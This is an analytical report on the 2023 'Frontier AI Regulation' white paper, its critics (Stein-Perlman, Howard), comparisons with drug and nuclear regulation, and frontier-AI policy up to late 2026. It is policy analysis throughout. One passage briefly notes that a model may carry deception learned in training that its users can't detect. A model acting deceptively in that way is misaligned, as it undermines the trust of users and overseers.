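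Justin Bullock, a co-author of the paper, accepted that the proposals were unambitious and explained that the group had sought measures that people with very different views could agree on. Bullock didn't think any regulator could guarantee perfect compliance, or that the models of 2023 and the near future required it. The aim was to set up a normal regulatory process before more dangerous models arrived. Bullock also noted that the licensing section mentioned oversight of development. Stein-Perlman replied that the paper presented this oversight as a way for regulators to learn and left out its more direct use in catching violations.

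Markus Anderljung went further towards the critic's position. Anderljung thought governments would need to require something like licences to deploy models, and ideally to train especially risky ones. Cloud companies could help by checking whether customers who buy very large amounts of compute have the right licence. Anderljung wanted "the more intense versions" of the paper's proposals, but still saw a problem with imposing rules while the requirements were so undeveloped. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Anderljung said the main thing governments should do was properly regulate the next generation of frontier models.

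Stein-Perlman is right that penalties are a poor remedy for the worst cases. The paper's own account of proliferation implies as much, since a fine can't recall a stolen or published model. But the authors offered licensing as an alternative because they knew penalties come too late, so the disagreement is about when to introduce it. Anderljung's reply also suggests that the paper was cautious partly because twenty-four people had to agree on it, so its mild tone is not a reliable measure of how much regulation its lead author thought necessary.

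### What drug regulation suggests about waiting

People who want licences for AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined why that system works and whether it would suit frontier models. Under this system, which they call approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

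This works for drugs because regulators can identify the product, the company and the likely harms. The product is a particular molecule. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and researchers can estimate how often it occurs. Trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and professional bodies.

AI fits these conditions badly. Fine-tuning or added software can change how dangerous a model is, so it isn't clear when a modified model should count as a new product that needs approval. Testers also tend to look for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. More than 60,000 government examiners supervise American banks, and AI developers face nothing like that supervision.

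Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests. Five years after it approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies on them. This supports the white paper's caution, although Carpenter and Ezell stress that better tests or changes in the industry could make approval regulation workable later.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also describes how American drug law developed in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but gave it no general power to block new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and statistics and a series of crises. In 1962 Congress also required proof that a drug works. Regulators could likewise use lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, to learn what stricter ones should contain.

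But the same history also gives a reason not to wait. Carpenter and Ezell write that a regulator's ability to set rules for testing "depends heavily upon gatekeeping". A company that needs approval has a strong reason to run the tests the regulator wants and run them properly, especially if it hopes to get more products approved in future. Drug trial standards developed alongside the FDA's reviews, and the FDA could block a drug decades before companies had to prove that their drugs worked. If AI regulation follows this pattern, governments may not get good standards until they can refuse permission.

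A limited licence introduced early might therefore produce better standards than a long period of voluntary work. Its first version could require only a few things that regulators already know how to check, such as basic security and a completed risk assessment. Time is also a concern, since the 1962 requirement came 56 years after the first drug law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience is a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first severe accident.

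### Broad duties before detailed rules

In 2024, Anderljung and Korinek, who co-wrote the white paper, suggested ways to regulate before detailed standards were ready. They proposed a new federal body, perhaps within the Department of Commerce, that could turn standards into binding rules, punish violations and run a licensing system. For the riskiest models, they suggested safety cases, in which the regulator would examine the company's evidence and decide which risks were acceptable. This suits a government that knows less than the industry, because the regulator would not have to invent every test itself.

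*From Principles to Rules*, whose authors include Anderljung and his white paper co-author Jonas Schuett, develops this idea by distinguishing specific rules from broad principles. A rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular procedure, while a principle might only require frontier AI to be safe and secure. It is easier to check whether a company has followed a rule, but rules go out of date and encourage companies to look for loopholes. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but companies can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator.

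Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin by making broad principles compulsory, have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently build the regulator's expertise. Regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. More specific rules should follow as good practices emerge, although a few could come immediately, such as a list of the information that companies must report.

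This puts a general legal duty first and the details later, whereas the 2023 white paper proposed developing detailed standards first and perhaps making them law afterwards. Schuett and colleagues also advise keeping most voluntary standards fairly general at the start, although the white paper called for "clear and concrete" ones. They take no position on whether governments should enforce the duty through licences, fines or something else.

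"Frontier AI Regulation" bases its recommendation on several assumptions, and accepts that more detailed rules might be better if they are wrong. It assumes, for example, that developers are best placed to invent safety methods, and that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can write their own. The second assumption is plausible but hard to rely on in 2024, since the paper also describes regulators as short of expertise and information. An inexperienced regulator might not notice a serious flaw in a company's long, technical safety case.

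American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with specific rules and moving towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But the US government started out with more nuclear expertise than the industry, because the technology began in the military. AI regulators start with less expertise than the companies they would regulate, and under either approach they would need to hire people who can tell a sound test from a poor one.

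## How did critics respond, and how much of the proposal became policy?

Zach Stein-Perlman thought governments should do more than the white paper proposed, while Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, thought the proposal was dangerous. Co-authors Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung had given Howard drafts before publication so he could look for flaws, and another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped sharpen the criticism. Howard published his critique, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, on 10 July 2023, four days after the paper came out.

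### Howard's argument

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a foundation model, because it is general-purpose and can handle almost any task, just as nobody can make a pen or a computer that is useless to blackmailers. A developer who has to ensure safety can therefore only withhold the model itself from the public and sell a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff can still fine-tune the full model, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

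Howard expected that if AI became extremely powerful, nobody with serious money or ambition would settle for the restricted version. In 2023 a large company could train its own model for roughly $100 million, and a less scrupulous one could bribe or blackmail someone for a copy. The rules would then deny full access to the general public but not to rich organisations or thieves. Howard also doubted that governments could police training, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet. He thought real enforcement would require surveillance of everybody's computers.

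Howard would regulate the use of models rather than their training, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need a safety audit first. Governments would also secure equipment such as the machines that print DNA.

This last step is the weakest, since it doesn't address the white paper's points about theft and internal use before release. Howard's own account of bribery and blackmail is a good argument for the white paper's security standard. Liability also does little to deter a hostile state.

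The warning about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, although licensing would not be the only cause of concentration. Howard noted in July 2023 that no major commercial model's weights were available, though no law required companies to withhold them. Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US companies building frontier systems at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Cost and commercial secrecy had concentrated the industry without a licensing law. A licensing requirement could still make that concentration harder to reverse, since newcomers would need permission to catch up.

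### Why the standards conflict with open-weight release

Several of the safety standards only work if the developer can check who its users are, limit fine-tuning and withdraw the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. Howard pointed out that an open model could have the same training and data as an approved closed one and still not offer the same guarantees, because any user could retrain it for another purpose.

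Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets academics study large models. They wanted to hold back only potentially dangerous models, and compared this to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. A software embargo ends when the fix is ready, but in 2023 nobody knew how to build safeguards that a determined user couldn't remove by fine-tuning, so the restriction on models might have lasted indefinitely.

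Howard nevertheless went too far in calling the proposals incompatible with open frontier models. A developer whose model was placed in the "no severe risk" tier could presumably publish the weights. The uncertain tier is a bigger obstacle, because its limits on sharing weights rule out a public download. A developer with a model in that tier might wait a year while its closed competitors sold theirs.

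Howard argues in favour of open models that they let far more people find flaws and build defences, and that a society relying on a few closed models has a few points of failure. Openness makes people safer only if wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among their main uncertainties. The answer may differ by type of threat, since a software maker can release a fix in days but a vaccine takes much longer.

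### Concentration of power and regulatory capture

In the November 2023 version of the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. They wanted governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to useful, low-risk AI systems. They also warned that corrupt or authoritarian governments could misuse control over AI, and that regulators might broaden their definition of danger until it burdened harmless models. A legislature could guard against this by listing the factors regulators must consider.

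These measures don't answer Howard's main point. Competition law can stop a company from abusing its market position, but neither it nor wide access to low-risk models gives outsiders the powerful one. Under the white paper's strictest tier, a company may keep a model that is too dangerous to release, but Anderljung and colleagues didn't settle how far the company could use that model for its own business. This question is no longer hypothetical, since VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

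Anderljung and colleagues also only partly address the risk that governments could abuse their regulatory authority. They ask who should hold that authority, what checks it needs and how much power it requires at a minimum, but leave these questions open.

Howard also noted that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. A company that helps write the rules may favour ones its rivals can't afford to follow. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung and colleagues called such suspicion "healthy" and urged readers to take little for granted. In the paper itself, they proposed seeking detailed input from academics and civil society before governments implemented anything. Licences might protect the companies from competitors, but audits, delays and fines would cost them money. The companies' involvement is a good reason to check the claims that suit them, such as the case against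 publishing weights, but it doesn't show that those claims are wrong.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, revived the charge of "regulatory capture" in response. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups can't, and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

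That objection is strong against a rule that covers every model, but much weaker against the white paper's approach, which would exempt small models from the start. The difficult case is a business that customises a frontier model, because the customised version could have the same dangers as the original and someone would have to be responsible for them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

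Ball and Ramakrishnan instead proposed exempting small firms by applying the rules only to large developers, regardless of which models they build. Their illustrative clause would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Some of their arguments add to Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute that one model used to generate training data for another.

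Applying the rules to a model once a dangerous ability is found would have a different flaw, because companies would have a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that some risks aren't tied to any single model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compared AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes risky in this way, which is one reason regulators approve drugs one at a time.

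Howard's preferred approach, regulating how models are used, also drew criticism. Users can't detect deception that a model learned in training, and rules about use can apply far too broadly. A Texas bill that legislators considered in 2025 might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

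The spending trigger is a better way to decide who must follow the rules than the white paper's compute threshold, because it is easier for legislators to understand and needs less frequent updating. However, it would miss a low-spending newcomer with a dangerous model, and it doesn't specify what covered companies must do. The four standards could define those duties. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that a government could license either the activity or the company.

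### Reporting duties and company plans, 2023 to 2025

The first American measure to resemble the proposal was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, which mainly gave the government visibility into AI development. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report on the training, their security and the results of their safety tests. It also directed NIST to write testing guidelines, which fits the first building block. The order neither required companies to act on bad test results nor allowed officials to stop a release.

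President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could end its reporting duty that day because the duty rested on the order and not on a statute written for AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new administration's aim as winning the AI race, particularly against China, by removing obstacles to innovation.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (The Framework Newsletter, 2026). The Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

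Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to set risk tiers before deciding whether to go ahead with a model. All four of the white paper's standards therefore appear in the European system, although each company defines its own tiers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Companies do not need its approval to release a model, but from August 2026 the Commission is due to have powers under the Act to fine them and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

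California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a plan explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, decide whether to deploy a model and respond to incidents. The plan must cover the subjects of all four proposed standards, but the company decides what to promise. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own plan, but the law gives the state no power to block a release.

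The plan must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This is close to the white paper's idea of turning company practice into legal duty. But SB 53 doesn't name a standard or require anyone to adopt one, so the clause's effect will depend on the standards that other bodies write.

Other states followed California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the state's bill with that of SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. By October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as having laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

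### Voluntary testing and sudden bans in 2026

Federal policy changed again on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks under the order. This testing can also build on developers' existing voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order covers a version of the first standard and brings in government testers for the second.

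The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance for new models, though a summary on Mondaq suggests that developers may find it risky to refuse. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. This suggests that regulatory capture can weaken rules as well as tighten them.

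Ten days after the order, the government restricted access to two models anyway. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the events. On 12 June, an export control directive barred everyone who wasn't a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government would allow a chosen group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide a day later. In June, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

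Chatham House called this "ad hoc government control". For a few weeks the United States had something like a licensing system, but without the published safety standards that the white paper proposed as the basis for a licence. Defenders in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and the European Union lost its offer of access days after receiving it.

Howard had predicted a division between those with full access and everyone else, and one had now appeared, partly along national lines. Yet the reason for limiting Mythos was its apparent skill at hacking, the sort of danger the white paper described. Anthropic had already restricted the model in April so that selected organisations could repair their systems first, which seems a reasonable use of staged release. The government's later changes of direction are harder to defend, and clear standards would have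 made them easier to challenge.

### The accord and the bills

In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines they accepted in December. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors will therefore start before the standards are due, and none of the deadlines covers completing the audits.

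Three proposals in Congress would replace promises with legal requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill meant to set uniform national rules. Its requirements included independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

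The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Standards it contains | Who checks | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023, revoked | Reporting of test results | Federal government receives reports | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | All four, with tiers set by the company | AI Office | No prior approval, but it can order withdrawal |
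| California's SB 53 | All four, as topics in a company's plan | State attorney general | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing, with government testers | NSA and other agencies | Not under the order, but officials used export controls |
| White House accord | Outside auditors; other standards left to companies | Auditors and board committees | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | Evaluations and outside checks | Independent organisations and a new regulator | Yes |
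| MONITOR Act, bill | Evaluations, outside checks and approval before release | Independent organisations and a new regulator | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Evaluations, outside checks and release tied to safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

MONITOR is closest to the white paper's deployment licence. SAFE goes beyond the original list by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which resembles the paper's suggestion that developers avoid large jumps. SAFE's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Congress would give officials the power to refuse before they had detailed standards to apply,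 while Anderljung and colleagues recommended the opposite order.

### Did the paper influence any of this?

The white paper used 10^26 operations as its example of a threshold, and the same figure appears in Biden's order and SB 53. Neither text cites the paper or gives a source for the number, so it is unclear whether officials took it from the paper. The AI Act doesn't cite the paper either.

The main ideas were circulating before the paper came out in July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that versions of their four standards were already under consideration in regulatory proposals, and they quoted the head of RAND, a research organisation, calling for a licensing system. Howard treated the European Parliament's earlier draft of the AI Act as another example of the same approach. The paper and the people drafting laws probably drew on the same discussions, which would explain much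 of the resemblance between their proposals.

The paper's effect on other researchers is easier to trace than its effect on law, because researchers cite it, dispute it and borrow its definitions. Some of their work may have reached officials, but crediting the paper with any particular law would require a citation or an account from someone who helped draft that law.
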